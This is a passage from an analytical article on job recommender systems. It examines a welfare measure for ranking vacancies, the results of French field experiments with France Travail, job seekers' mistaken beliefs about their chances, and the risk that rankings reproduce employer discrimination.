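A low application rate doesn't guarantee that ranking by p_h works, because the rate may be low only because few people read the list. Suppose only one in a hundred people who receive E and F reads about them. The recorded application rates fall to 0.9% and 0.5%, which look low enough for p_h to work. But 90% of the readers still want to apply for E, and showing E is still worth more than showing F. If the system used the recorded rates, both p_h and the formula for Γ would put F first.

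So the application rate needs to be low among people who consider the vacancy. In the first French experiment, people applied roughly once for every nine clicks. Even if only the people who clicked had considered a vacancy, *m* at that rate would be about 1.06, so p_h was probably a good substitute there. That rate is an average, so there could still be a few vacancies for which most readers would apply.

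### Computing Γ from applications and hires

Bied and colleagues describe two ways to compute Γ in practice. One is to estimate utility and success probability separately and put them into the original formula. This requires a way to turn records, such as a job seeker's stated criteria, into a measure of utility.

The other way, which they used to compare algorithms, doesn't require an estimate of utility. With σ = 1, the probability of not applying, 1 − p_a, is 1/(1 + exp(Δ)). Taking logarithms gives −log(1 − p_a) = log(1 + exp(Δ)), which is the part of Γ that depends on the surplus. Therefore

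Γ = p × [−log(1 − p_a)]

A system can compute this from two predictions. One model estimates the chance that a person applies for a vacancy she sees, and another estimates the chance that an application leads to a hire. Data for the hiring model are scarce. In the second French experiment, job seekers saw 309,730 recommendations and made only 1,752 applications.

The formula gives Γ in units of σ. This doesn't affect the ranking for one person, because multiplying all her scores by the same σ leaves their order unchanged. It would matter to an agency that wanted to know which of two people would benefit more from a recommendation, since σ may differ between them.

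Economists have long used a more general version of this formula, called the logsum, to value sets of options. *The logsum as an evaluation measure* states the conditions under which it works, including that the unobserved parts of the options' utilities are independent and follow an extreme value distribution, which has a longer right tail than left. Here the options are applying and not applying, and the difference between their unobserved parts follows a logistic distribution.

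The application data measure how often people find a vacancy worth pursuing, while the assumed distribution of taste shocks determines how much they gain from those vacancies. Bied and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't identify the exact distribution. They compare logistic, extreme value and normal shocks, and *m* increases with p_a for all three, but at different rates. As the application probability rises from 0.1% to 1%, *m* increases by about 22% with normal shocks and by less than half a percent with logistic shocks. The case for using p_h when few people apply is therefore weaker if taste shocks are normal.

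The formula can also go wrong if job seekers who look alike to the system have very different tastes. Suppose every job seeker would apply for one vacancy with probability 0.5. For a second vacancy, half of them would apply with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1, and the system can't tell which half a person belongs to. Both vacancies have an average application probability of 0.5, so the formula multiplies *p* by 0.69 for both. The correct multiplier for the second vacancy is the average of the two halves' multipliers, 2.30 and 0.11, which is 1.20. If both vacancies have the same success probability, the second is worth 74% more, but the formula scores them equally.

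Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, show how much a media platform can lose this way, even though the users in their model are fully rational. The platform shows two items per visit. Everyone finds popular items equally appealing on average, while most people dislike niche items and a few love them. If the enthusiasts are rare enough, the platform gets the most engagement by never showing a niche item.

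Besbes and colleagues propose showing one item of each kind, then switching to only popular items if the user's choices suggest she isn't an enthusiast. For a platform that gives each visit 99% of the weight of the one before, this policy reduces engagement by 0.12% and raises utility by 53%. The enthusiasts are too few to have much effect on engagement, but each gains a lot. A job site would find it harder to learn people's tastes this way, because job seekers apply rarely and leave once they find work.

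*Empirical welfare analysis for discrete choice* (Bhattacharya, 2018) develops methods for measuring welfare without assuming a particular distribution of tastes, including when people gain or lose an option. For vacancies, a researcher could use the fact that Γ rises at a rate of *p* times p_a as utility increases. She would observe how the application probability changes as the wage rises from a level at which nobody applies, and add up the resulting increases in Γ. This would require a wide range of wages for otherwise similar jobs. She would also need to hold the success probability constant, which is difficult because better-paid jobs attract more competitors.

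Computing Γ from behaviour also assumes that people apply only when they expect to gain. A job seeker may apply out of habit, or because she will lose her benefits unless she shows that she is looking for work. These applications raise p_a, and the formula counts them as evidence of a good job. The formula corrects for the missing success probability but not for people acting against their own aims, so it could still make the same mistake as the smart pantry.

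## What the French field experiments found

To compute Γ, Bied and colleagues needed data on what people do when they see particular vacancies. They got it from two randomized experiments with France Travail, in March 2022 and June 2023, which also compared several ranking algorithms. About 50,000 job seekers took part, enough to show which lists led people to apply. But the experiments recorded only 35 hires in total, so they provide much less evidence about which lists led to jobs.

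### One email with ten vacancies

Both experiments took place in Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes, the region around Lyon. The researchers drew a random sample of registered job seekers who were looking for work and had allowed the agency to email them. Each person received one email with a link to an online survey, which showed ten vacancies. A random draw decided which algorithm chose the ten.

In March 2022, the researchers invited 102,314 people, and 18,947 enrolled by opening the survey. In June 2023, they invited 150,000 and enrolled 30,973. Participants saw ten vacancies and rated the top few on a scale out of 10. They could then open any of the ten vacancies on France Travail's website and apply. Some groups also saw scores or explanations beside the vacancies. The results below combine all groups that used the same algorithm.

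People were assigned to the algorithms at random, so the groups should have been similar in age, skills and eagerness to find work, apart from chance differences. If one group applied for jobs much more than another, the list they received was probably the reason. Neither experiment had a group that received no recommendations, so we can use the results to compare the algorithms with each other, but not to judge whether any of them is better than searching without help.

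Enrolment was also voluntary, and about four in five of the people invited didn't enrol. This shouldn't distort the comparison between algorithms, because everyone received the same invitation, at least in June 2023, according to the trial's registry entry (Bied, 2025, *Designing Job Recommendation Algorithms for Job Seekers: Second Beta Test*). But the results describe people who open such emails, and they may be more active or more hopeful than the rest.

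Researchers register trials in advance so that they can't later report only the outcomes that turned out well. *Designing job recommendation algorithms for job seekers* (Bied, 2022) registered the March 2022 experiment before it began. The planned outcomes included the length of unemployment and general effects on hiring, neither of which the team's paper uses. The June 2023 experiment entered the registry only in September 2025, more than two years after the emails went out. The paper calls that experiment's outcomes preregistered, but the entry came too late to guard against selective reporting. This is less worrying because the outcomes are nearly the same as those in the paper's analysis of the earlier experiment.

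### Ranking by criteria, by hires or by both

The March 2022 experiment compared two algorithms and three mixtures of them.

U-REC is the simplified copy of France Travail's formula. It scores how well each vacancy fits the job seeker's stated criteria, but doesn't predict what anyone will do. The researchers treat this score as a rough measure of utility.

VADORE.0 is a neural network that predicts hires. The researchers trained it on the records of people who had found work through the agency's vacancies. For each person, they adjusted the network until the vacancy that led to the hire scored higher than others by a set margin. The network uses location, skills and other information, including the text of the advertisement. The researchers treat its score mainly as a measure of the success probability, but the score must also contain some information about what people like, because they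 only get jobs they wanted enough to apply for.

The two algorithms produce very different lists. The researchers compared them for 60,299 job seekers in transport and logistics, who had 18,873 vacancies to choose from. On average, VADORE.0's top vacancy came 2,027th in U-REC's ranking, and U-REC's top vacancy came 4,403rd in VADORE.0's.

To make the mixtures, the researchers pooled the top 25 vacancies from each ranking, plus any in the top 50 of one and the top 100 of the other. They kept the quarter, half or three quarters of the pool with the highest hiring scores, sorted these by stated criteria, and showed the first ten.

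The half-and-half mixture favors VADORE.0 more than its name suggests. If the pool consists of 25 vacancies from each ranking, with none in common, the half with the highest hiring scores is exactly VADORE.0's top 25, so the mixture only re-sorts those vacancies by the stated criteria. Keeping three quarters of the pool would add about a dozen vacancies from U-REC's top 25, which would take most of the ten places because they fit the criteria best. The average scores for fit with the criteria are consistent with this explanation. On a scale from zero to one, the three-quarters mixture scored 0.05 below U-REC, the half-and-half mixture 0.16 below, and VADORE.0 0.19 below.

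The half-and-half mixture had the highest ratings and the most clicks. Participants rated its vacancies 0.24 points higher than U-REC's and clicked on them about 15% more often. For VADORE.0, the gains over U-REC were 0.15 points and 11%. Applications were too rare to show which algorithm led to more of them. VADORE.0 had the largest gain over U-REC, at 0.07 percentage points, but the standard error was 0.04, so the difference could be due to chance.

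The model predicts that a ranking that combines utility and success probability will beat a ranking by either alone. The result is in the predicted direction, but it is stronger evidence for moving away from U-REC than for mixing the two. The mixture led VADORE.0 by 0.09 rating points and by 0.18 percentage points in clicks. With about 3,800 people in each group, the standard errors for these comparisons were about 0.05 and 0.2, so the lead in clicks could easily be due to chance, and the lead in ratings might also be.

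Even VADORE.0's lead over U-REC in ratings depends on the analysis. In *Toward Job Recommendation for All*, Bied, Nathan and colleagues reported an earlier comparison from the same experiment, with average ratings of 5.15 for VADORE.0 and 5.17 for U-REC. However, people who received VADORE.0's lists clicked more and thought they had a slightly better chance of getting the jobs. People who disliked a vacancy made the same complaints about both systems, for example that the job was too far away.

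### Adding applications to the prediction

After the March 2022 experiment, the researchers built new algorithms that used more information about what job seekers want.

APPLICATION predicts which vacancies a person will apply for. It can learn from many more examples than an algorithm trained on hires. The records that Bied, Nathan and colleagues used contained 1.29 million applications and 242,000 hires.

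VADORE.2 still predicts hires, but in two steps. VADORE.0 first selects 1,000 vacancies for each job seeker, and a larger network then re-ranks them. This network also takes into account how well each vacancy fits each of the stated criteria and how likely the person is to apply. With only 1,000 vacancies to rank, it is practical to compare each one with the job seeker in more detail, for example by calculating the distance from home. Bied, Nathan and colleagues tested the algorithms on past records. VADORE.0 placed the job a person actually got in its top ten for 23% of the people hired, and VADORE.2 did so for 30%.

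XGBOOST also predicts hires, but it uses many simple decision trees instead of a neural network. The researchers included it to find out whether differences between algorithms came from the outcome they predict or from the technique. But the comparison with VADORE.0 may not isolate the technique. In the tests on past records, XGBOOST had the detailed comparisons between job seeker and vacancy that VADORE.0 lacked. If it also had them in the experiment, better information could explain its advantage.

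The last new algorithm was an equal mixture of VADORE.2 and U-REC. The researchers kept U-REC and a version of VADORE.0 retrained on newer data for comparison.

The researchers also gave one group recommendations from France Travail's real system, which applies strict filters. They left this group out of the analysis because about 15% of its members got no recommendations and about half got fewer than ten. The results therefore compare the new algorithms with a copy of the agency's system, which might perform better or worse than the original.

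The table gives the results for June 2023. Bied and colleagues published hiring rates instead of counts, so the last column gives the number of hires implied by each group's rate and size.

| Algorithm | What it ranks by | People | Average rating | Applications per 1,000 vacancies shown | Hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-REC | Fit with stated criteria | 2,100 | 4.9 | 3.1 | 1 |
| VADORE.0 | Predicted hires | 2,000 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 1 |
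| XGBOOST | Predicted hires | 2,000 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 3 |
| Mixture | Predicted hires, then stated criteria | 8,400 | 5.5 | 5.3 | 13 |
| VADORE.2 | Predicted hires, using predicted applications | 8,200 | 5.6 | 6.0 | 4 |
| APPLICATION | Predicted applications | 8,200 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 10 |

VADORE.2 and APPLICATION roughly doubled the application rate compared with U-REC, a gain far too large to be due to chance. Participants also gave higher ratings to the vacancies these two recommended and clicked on them more. This is the best-supported result of the two experiments, and it doesn't depend on the job-search model.

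Mixing in the stated criteria no longer helped with applications. The mixture had a lower application rate and a slightly lower average rating than VADORE.2 alone. VADORE.2 already takes the criteria into account and learns from the records how much each one matters. Re-sorting its choices with the agency's fixed weights loses some of that information.

Those weights may partly explain why U-REC did worst. Bied and colleagues estimated weights from the behaviour of transport and logistics job seekers who had clicked on vacancies during one week in 2019. In the agency's formula, occupation and skills count equally, and each counts more than three times as much as distance. When the job seekers decided whether to apply, distance mattered about as much as occupation, and skills mattered less than a third as much.

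Hires were extremely rare, and U-REC had only one from about 20,000 vacancies shown. Bied and colleagues' text gives U-REC's hiring rate as 0.42 per thousand vacancies, but their tables give 0.42 per ten thousand. Only the lower rate is consistent with the number of applications. At that rate, ten recommendations a week would bring a person about 0.02 jobs a year instead of 0.22, and the multiplier for job seekers who look ahead would be about 0.96 instead of 0.7.

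With so few hires, the experiment had little chance of detecting even large differences. If one algorithm led to 0.5 hires per ten thousand vacancies shown and another led to 1, an experiment would need about 47,000 participants in each group, each shown ten vacancies, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### What makes people apply

People may have applied more because the jobs were better or because they thought they had a better chance. Both matter in the model, because a vacancy's surplus rises with its utility and falls as 1/*p* rises. Bied and colleagues estimated how strongly each factor affects the application rate, using U-REC's score to measure utility and VADORE.0's score, converted into a probability, to measure *p*.

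The researchers used the random assignment as an instrument, which is a source of variation unrelated to errors in the two scores. Errors in a measure usually make its effect look smaller than it is, so simply comparing the vacancies that people applied for with those they ignored would probably have understated the effects of both scores. The average utility score and average 1/*p* differed between the algorithms' lists. The method finds the effects of utility and 1/*p* that best account for the differences in application rates between groups.

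Both effects had the expected sign and were statistically significant. With the instrument, the effect of 1/*p* was about 70% larger than in the simple comparison, which suggests that *p* is measured with substantial error.

The ratio of the two effects is an estimate of k̄ + R̄, the combined disutility of applying and of being rejected, in units of the utility score. The estimate was 0.016 with one statistical method and 0.024 with another. Ordinary browsing records from 2019 gave similar values, between 0.018 and 0.025.

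These costs are small on a scale from zero to one, but the reservation utility divides them by *p*. If the success probability falls from 6% to 2%, 1/*p* rises from about 17 to 50, and the reservation utility rises by between 0.53 and 0.80. A vacancy with a 2% chance would have to fit a person's criteria far better than one with a 6% chance to be equally worth an application.

The method assumes that the algorithms affect applications only through the two scores. Random assignment can't guarantee this, because it makes the groups of people alike, but the lists can still differ in ways that neither score measures. The results for APPLICATION and XGBOOST suggest that they do. The two algorithms' vacancies had nearly the same average estimated success probability (6.2% and 6.0%), and XGBOOST's fitted the stated criteria slightly better. Yet people applied for 6.9 of every thousand vacancies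 from APPLICATION and 5.3 of every thousand from XGBOOST. APPLICATION was trained on people's past applications, so its lists probably contained jobs that were attractive in other ways.

VADORE.0's lists may also have had such attractions, since every hire in its training data began with an application. The estimated effect of the success probability would then include some of the effect of those attractions. So the experiments leave little doubt that people respond to lists built with more information about hires and applications. They plausibly respond partly because they weigh their chances of being hired, as the model assumes, but the estimates can't rule out that they simply like the jobs on those lists more.

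### Building the welfare measure

The researchers compared the algorithms by Γ using the formula that requires only the success probability and the application probability. They didn't use these estimates of what drives applications because the result would have depended entirely on the scores from U-REC and VADORE.0.

The researchers estimated both probabilities from the June 2023 data. For the success probability, they fitted a formula to the applications participants made, using the algorithms' scores to predict which applications led to a hire. For the application probability, they fitted a similar formula to all the vacancies shown. Both formulas use the scores of every algorithm except XGBOOST. They could then calculate Γ for any job seeker and vacancy.

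They then picked the ten vacancies with the highest Γ for each participant from all those open at the time. These lists are the model optimum, and their value is a prediction because nobody received them.

A formula usually looks more accurate on the data used to fit it than on new data, so the researchers fitted the formulas on a random half of the participants and calculated the averages on the other half. They repeated this with 500 random splits and took the medians.

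The next table gives the average Γ for each algorithm, multiplied by 10,000. The last two columns compare the hires that the two formulas predict with the hires that the agency recorded, both per 10,000 vacancies shown.

| Algorithm | Γ × 10,000 | Share of model optimum | Predicted hires | Recorded hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-REC | 0.323 | 24% | 0.32 | 0.5 |
| XGBOOST | 0.825 | 61% | 0.82 | 1.5 |
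| VADORE.0 | 0.848 | 63% | 0.84 | 0.5 |
| Mixture | 0.990 | 73% | 0.99 | 1.5 |
| APPLICATION | 1.116 | 83% | 1.11 | 1.2 |
| VADORE.2 | 1.221 | 91% | 1.21 | 0.5 |
| Model optimum | 1.349 | 100% | 1.34 | – |

By this measure, a vacancy recommended by VADORE.2 is worth nearly four times as much to a job seeker as one recommended by U-REC, and VADORE.2 comes within 10% of the model optimum.

APPLICATION does almost as well, although in theory a ranking by applications can perform very badly. In these data, the vacancies people apply for seem to resemble the ones they get. In tests on past records, Bied, Nathan and colleagues compared the part of VADORE.2 that learned to predict applications with the part that learned to predict hires. The first ranked the job the person actually got in its top ten 28% of the time, and the second did so 29% of the time.

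### How much the welfare ranking depends on the model

Γ and predicted hires differ by less than 1% in every row of the table, as expected when people apply for so few vacancies. The experiment therefore can't show whether ranking by Γ is better than ranking by the joint hiring probability. The small difference also means the welfare measure values every expected hire almost equally. If the model is wrong about this, an algorithm that led to many hires in disappointing jobs would look better than it should.

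Since the measure is almost the same as predicted hires, recorded hires provide a check on it. The formulas predict about the right total, 31 hires compared with 32 recorded, but the wrong order. They predict 10 hires for VADORE.2, where the agency recorded 4, and 8 for the mixture, where it recorded 13. VADORE.2 has the highest value in the model, but its recorded hiring rate was no higher than U-REC's.

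The 13 to 4 split doesn't show that the mixture is better. If two algorithms were equally good and reached equally many people, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in twenty, and the table has several pairs to compare, which makes it more likely that one of them shows such a gap by chance. But VADORE.2's first place comes from the fitted formulas, and the recorded hires don't support it either.

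The formula for the success probability is the weaker of the two, because it depends on only 32 hires, about 16 in each half of the data. Only VADORE.2's score was a statistically significant predictor of which applications succeeded. This is some evidence for VADORE.2, since the applications came from people in all the groups. But the formula therefore gives a high success probability to vacancies that VADORE.2 scores highly, which are the ones on its lists. APPLICATION benefits in the same way from the other formula, because its score was the strongest predictor of applications. XGBOOST can't benefit, because neither formula includes its score.

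Bied and colleagues report a narrow 90% confidence interval for VADORE.2's value, from 1.205 to 1.236. This interval describes how precisely they know the average of the predicted values. The predictions themselves could change a good deal if another experiment produced a different 32 hires, and the interval largely leaves out that uncertainty.

The 91% figure has another weakness. To find the model optimum, the researchers picked the ten highest estimates from thousands of vacancies, and the highest of many uncertain estimates tend to be too high, so some of VADORE.2's apparent shortfall may not be real. But the figure compares VADORE.2 only with the best lists according to these formulas. A system with better information about job seekers might find better lists, so the shortfall from the best possible lists could be larger.

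A larger trial now under way should provide more direct evidence. The project's website, Vadore's *Using Data to Improve Job Search*, says that job seekers receive recommendations every week. In some local job markets nobody receives VADORE's recommendations, and in others a quarter of job seekers receive recommendations from France Travail's existing system. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, *Testing Recommender System with jobseekers in France*, describes exposure over a long period instead of a single email. These comparison groups allow the researchers to measure, without relying on Γ, whether the recommendations help people find work. The effect may be hard to detect, since Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues (2024), in *The Potential of Recommender Systems on the Labor Market*, found only a very small effect on employment in a different French trial with about 800,000 job seekers.

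## The chance of success: estimated, believed and unequal

Γ contains a single success probability, *p*, which the job seeker knows and the recommender system can estimate. In practice there are three probabilities, and they can differ widely. The first is the true chance that an application leads to a job. The second is the system's estimate, which affects which vacancies the job seeker sees. The third is her own belief, which affects whether she applies.

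The true chance of success varies enough to be worth estimating. In the French trial with about 800,000 job seekers, Behaghel, Gurgand and colleagues found that applications to the firms they recommended were 2.7 times as effective as those to the average firm.

### Estimating the chance from past applications

VADORE.0, the neural network trained on past hires, gives each vacancy a score that is good for ranking but isn't a probability. To convert it into one, Bied and colleagues took 79,097 applications by 34,255 job seekers from France Travail's records for five weeks in late 2019. Of these applications, 3,469 (4.4%) led to a hire. The researchers fitted a logistic curve to the outcomes:

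p = 1/(1 + exp(4.113 − 0.061 × score))

A score of zero corresponds to a 1.6% chance of success, and a score of 20 to about 5%.

The curve has a selection problem because the records contain outcomes only for people who applied. Bied and colleagues assume that non-applicants would have had the same chance of success as applicants with the same recorded information about the person and the vacancy. They defend this assumption on the grounds that the system records so much information.

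In the paper's own job-search model, people apply more often when their chances are good, which is a reason for doubt. If job seekers know something relevant that isn't in the records, such as that a former colleague works at the firm, applicants will have better chances than non-applicants with the same records.

Suppose half of a group of similar-looking job seekers have a 20% chance of getting a job with a utility of 2, and the other half have a 2% chance. With the costs from the earlier worked example, 82% of the first half would apply, but 5% of the second. The average chance in the group is 11%, but 19% of the applications succeed. A model trained on those applications would estimate *p* at 19% for everyone.

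This error doesn't affect the joint hiring probability, p_h. In the example, 43% of the group apply and 19% of them succeed, so 8.2% are hired, which is correct. The selection problem therefore doesn't distort a ranking by p_h, or a ranking by Γ where few people apply and Γ and p_h are nearly the same. The error matters when a service uses *p* by itself, for example to tell people their chances. Those who don't apply have an average chance of 5%, so telling them 19% would mislead them.

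The estimate also depends on which applications it comes from. For the vacancies shown in the June 2023 experiment, the 2019 curve gives average success probabilities from 3.9% for U-REC's lists to 7.5% for VADORE.0's. Bied and colleagues then made new estimates from the experiment's 1,752 applications, 32 of which led to a recorded hire, and the averages fell to between 0.4% and 1.9%. For VADORE.2's lists, the estimate fell from 6.5% to 1.9%.

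One possible reason is that the 2019 records include contacts that employers or caseworkers initiated, and an employer who makes contact first is probably already interested. People may also apply more casually when a vacancy arrives by email.

If every estimate is too high by the same factor, a ranking by p_h stays the same. But the reservation utility contains 1/*p*, so it changes. With the costs from the worked example, it rises from 1.5 to 5.3 when *p* falls from 6.5% to 1.9%. A service that computed Γ from separate estimates of utility and success probability could rank options quite differently depending on which year's applications it used.

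### What job seekers believe

Crépon and Gaillac, two of the economists behind the French experiments, also surveyed job seekers about their prospects. The answers make it doubtful that people know *p*.

Crépon, Frot and Gaillac (2026), in *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases*, asked people registered with France Travail how likely an application in their main target occupation was to lead to a job offer. They sorted people into optimists and pessimists using an algorithm they had trained on earlier surveys to predict how far each person's expectations of finding work would differ from the outcome. The optimists' answers averaged 30.9% and the pessimists' 20.5%. Even the pessimists' average is more than four times the 4.4% success rate in the 2019 records and about eleven times the rate in the June 2023 experiment. The comparison is rough, since the samples differ and some people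 decline offers, but these differences seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The answers may not be literal probabilities, however. The same pessimists put their chance of getting at least one offer in the next three months at 23%, hardly more than the chance they gave a single application. In a companion paper, *Biases-Informed Job Search Guidance*, Crépon, Frot and Gaillac (2026) found that people gave nearly the same probability for receiving at least one offer as for receiving at least three. They concluded that respondents probably didn't take the question about at least one offer literally.

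Beliefs about finding any job are easier to check, because the researchers can see who found one. The optimists put their chance of finding work within three months at 59% on average, and 31% found it. The pessimists put theirs at 15.8%, and 18.8% found work. There were about twice as many optimists as pessimists.

In *Job Seekers' Perceptions and Employment Prospects*, Mueller, Spinnewijn and Topa (2020) found a similar pattern in the United States when they compared unemployed people's expectations with what happened to them afterwards. People who had just lost their jobs were about right on average, but the long-term unemployed were far too hopeful. Individuals did not lower their expectations as months passed without a job. People also tended to underestimate good prospects and overestimate poor ones. In a job-search model fitted to these data, correcting these mistakes reduced the share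 of workers unemployed for more than six months by 2 to 3 percentage points.

These beliefs are about finding any job, not getting a particular one. But if people misjudge individual vacancies in the same way, they will overestimate their chances most for the jobs they are least likely to get, where a mistake does the most harm.

### What a recommendation is worth to someone who misjudges the odds

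The calculation below extends Bied and colleagues' model to find the value of showing a vacancy to someone who is wrong about *p*, which their paper doesn't calculate. The extension holds the job seeker's outside option fixed.

Let p_b be the success probability she believes in. She decides whether to apply using p_b, but the true *p* determines what happens next. Her believed surplus is Δ_b = U − U∗(p_b), and with σ = 1 she applies with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ_b)). The value of showing her the vacancy is

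p log(1 + exp(Δ_b)) − (k̄ + R̄)(1 − p/p_b) × (probability that she applies)

If her belief is correct, the second term is zero and the value equals Γ.

Vacancy A in the earlier comparison has a utility of 3 and a success probability of 0.02. Suppose the job seeker believes her chance is 0.2 and, as before, rV₀ − R̄ = 0 and k̄ + R̄ = 0.1. She thinks the reservation utility is 0.5 when it is really 5, so she applies 92% of the time. When she applies, the job would be worth 3.29 to her on average, including the taste shock. With a 2% chance of getting it, her expected gain from each application is 0.066. Subtracting k̄ + R̄ leaves an average loss of 0.034 per application, so showing her the vacancy is worth −0.032.

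If she knew the odds, she would apply only 12% of the time, when something about the job appealed to her strongly. Showing it to her would then be worth +0.003. Γ can never be negative for an informed person, because she can always decline. If she doesn't know which vacancies to decline, showing her one can have negative value.

For a long shot like this one, even a small mistake is enough to make the value negative. If she believes her chance is 3% instead of 2%, the value is −0.003. But overconfidence hardly matters when the odds are good. For a vacancy with a utility of zero and a true success probability of 50%, someone who believes it is 90% gets 0.2% less value than someone who knows the true probability.

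Suppose instead that she is underconfident and believes her chance of getting the job with a utility of 3 is 0.02, when it is really 0.2. She applies 12% of the time, and showing her the vacancy is worth 0.133. It would be worth 0.516 if she knew the odds, so she misses about three quarters of the possible gain. But a recommendation can't harm her in this model, because any vacancy that looks worthwhile to her is even better than she thinks.

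| True chance | Believed chance | Probability of applying | Value of showing the vacancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.003 |
| 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.42 | −0.003 |
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.92 | −0.032 |
| 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.133 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.516 |

Mistaken beliefs also undermine the method that computes Γ from applications and hires by multiplying *p* by −log(1 − p_a). Suppose 92% of job seekers apply for vacancy A, partly because they all overestimate their chances. The method then gives A a value of 0.052, which is higher than the 0.035 for vacancy D, a job with a utility of 2 and a success probability of 0.05.

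How much this matters in France depends on the cost of applying. Bied and colleagues estimate from the 2019 browsing records that k̄ + R̄ is between 0.018 and 0.028 in units of σ. Suppose a job seeker believes every application has a 20% chance of success and applies for only a small fraction of vacancies. At those costs, her applications benefit her on average only if their true chance of success is above a threshold between 1.7% and 2.5%. Applications in the 2019 records succeeded 4.4% of the time, well above this threshold. Those in the June 2023 experiment succeeded 1.8% of the time, so overconfident participants may have gained little or nothing from applying.

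That is only a rough indication, because the cost estimates come from a model in which people know their chances. If people respond weakly to differences in *p* because they don't notice them, the cost of applying is higher than estimated, and so is the threshold.

### Ranking by the odds or showing them

A service can deal with mistaken beliefs by changing the list or by telling people their chances. For an overconfident job seeker, changing the list provides most of the benefit. Removing vacancy A raises its value to her from −0.032 to zero, and telling her her chances would raise it only slightly more, to 0.003. For the pessimist, moving a vacancy up the list gains only a quarter of its value, because she will look at it but usually still not apply. She gains the rest only if she learns that her chances are better than she thinks.

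The French team once emphasized this use of their predictions more. In the abstract of a seminar paper, *Designing labor market recommender systems*, Crépon, Bied and colleagues (2023) argued that machine learning is most useful for estimating quantities that job seekers struggle to find out themselves. They also concluded that, when expectations are biased, a ranking that combines utility and success probability is best at finding vacancies people wouldn't have thought of.

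In the model, accurate information can't make a job seeker's decision worse. But people's expectations of success also affect how hard they search. *Biases-Informed Job Search Guidance* estimates a job-search model that includes this effect. Correcting pessimists' beliefs about how often they will get offers raises their search effort by 34% and their chance of finding work within three months by 1.3 percentage points. The effect on optimists is ambiguous. They become less choosy about wages, which helps them find work, but they also search less because searching seems less worthwhile.

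Both French field experiments varied the information shown beside vacancies, so they provide some evidence on what happens when people see more of it. In March 2022, half the participants saw star ratings on their first two vacancies, which summarized the fit with their criteria and their predicted chance of being hired. The stars lowered participants' own ratings of those vacancies under all five algorithms, by 0.14 points out of 10 on average, and this drop is too consistent to be due to chance. Clicks and applications also fell slightly, but those changes could be due to chance.

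In June 2023, Bied and colleagues tested personalized scores and two kinds of explanation on the lists from VADORE.2, APPLICATION and the mixture. The table shows the results averaged over the three algorithms.

| Information beside the vacancies | Average rating | Clicks per 1,000 vacancies shown | Applications per 1,000 vacancies shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.55 | 39.5 | 6.2 |
| Scores | 5.63 | 33.3 | 5.9 |
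| Explanation | 5.63 | 31.9 | 6.0 |
| Explanation+ | 5.64 | 32.5 | 6.1 |

Extra information cut clicks by about a sixth, far more than chance would explain, while applications hardly changed. The information may have helped people rule out unsuitable vacancies without opening them. If so, a system trained on clicks would count it as a failure, even though it saved people time and reduced applications little or not at all. But the estimates for applications are imprecise and compatible with a fall of up to about 15%. Ratings rose slightly, whereas in 2022 they fell.

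Neither experiment tested what happens when a job seeker learns that her chance of success is 2%. The 2022 star ratings combined information about her chances with information about fit, so the separate effects of the two are unknown. Stars can also mislead. A vacancy could get a high rating because its chance of success is 6% when most others have 2%, and a job seeker who already believes her chance is 20% might take the rating as confirmation.

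People may also change their behaviour without changing their beliefs. In an experiment with 52,465 job seekers, Crépon and colleagues sent pessimists a message about how many hours similar people spent searching and what wages they aimed for. The pessimists searched for 0.9 hours more per week and raised the lowest wage they would accept by 1.9%, but their measured beliefs about the job market barely moved. The message didn't include their own odds, so the result doesn't show that giving people their odds would fail to change their beliefs. But a service that displays the odds would need to check whether people believe them, because a change in applications wouldn't show that they do.

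### When the chance is low because employers discriminate

Even a perfect estimate of *p* can lead to an unfair ranking. A low *p* reduces Γ by the same amount whether the person lacks a skill the job requires or the employer discriminates against people like her.

Suppose two equally qualified people have the same tastes and costs. A good job has a utility of 3. The first person would get it with probability 0.2, but the second would get it with probability 0.1 because the employer discriminates against them. An ordinary job has a utility of 1, and both would get it with probability 0.3. For the first person, Γ is 0.516 for the good job and 0.324 for the ordinary one, so the good job ranks first. For the second person, the good job's Γ is only 0.213, which is below the ordinary job's 0.324, so the ordinary job ranks first.

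If the list has room for only one vacancy, the second person never sees the better job, although she would have applied for it 88% of the time. The ranking is still the best one for her, given how the employer behaves. But if everyone in her group is ranked jobs this way, they are all steered away from the better job. Fewer of them then apply, so the employer rejects fewer and the discrimination is harder to detect. The employer also hires fewer of them, and the next model learns from those hires.

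The French algorithms could reproduce such patterns. VADORE.0's inputs include each job seeker's age, sex and number of children, so if employers in some occupations have favoured men, the network can learn to score those vacancies lower for women. Removing sex from the inputs might not prevent this, because other inputs, such as working hours and past occupations, may be related to it.

Ranking by stated criteria avoids predictions about employers, and U-REC uses no demographic data. But the criteria can reflect inequality too. U-REC uses the lowest wage a person says she would accept, and Crépon and colleagues found that women were more pessimistic about wages than men. Women's estimates of the chance that an offer would pay more than the median for their occupation and region were about 6 percentage points lower. A woman who asks for less because she expects less may therefore see worse-paid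 jobs near the top of her list.

One reply to this objection is to add a fairness constraint, such as a rule that equally qualified men and women must see good jobs equally often. Bied and colleagues see promise in adjusting the lists this way after the system has ranked the vacancies. But the constraint may reduce the expected gain of the person it is meant to help. In the example, replacing the ordinary job with the good one lowers the value of the second person's list by 0.11. The loss is much smaller on a list of ten, where the good job would replace only the tenth-best vacancy. The benefits go partly to others, such as later applicants who face an employer more used to hiring people like them. Someone has to decide how much of one person's expected gain to give up for these benefits, and Γ can't be used to decide this because it measures only her own welfare.

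Exploration is a better remedy when the estimate is wrong than when the employer discriminates. A system explores when it shows some vacancies with uncertain prospects to learn from the results. If few women have applied for a type of job, the system may underestimate their chances, and more applications could correct the error. But it would need many of them. To reliably tell a 2% success rate from a 4% one, a service would need about 1,100 applications from each of the two groups it compares, and the whole June 2023 experiment produced fewer than the roughly 2,200 this requires. If women's chances really are low because employers discriminate, exploration only confirms this, and the women who apply spend time on applications that will probably fail.

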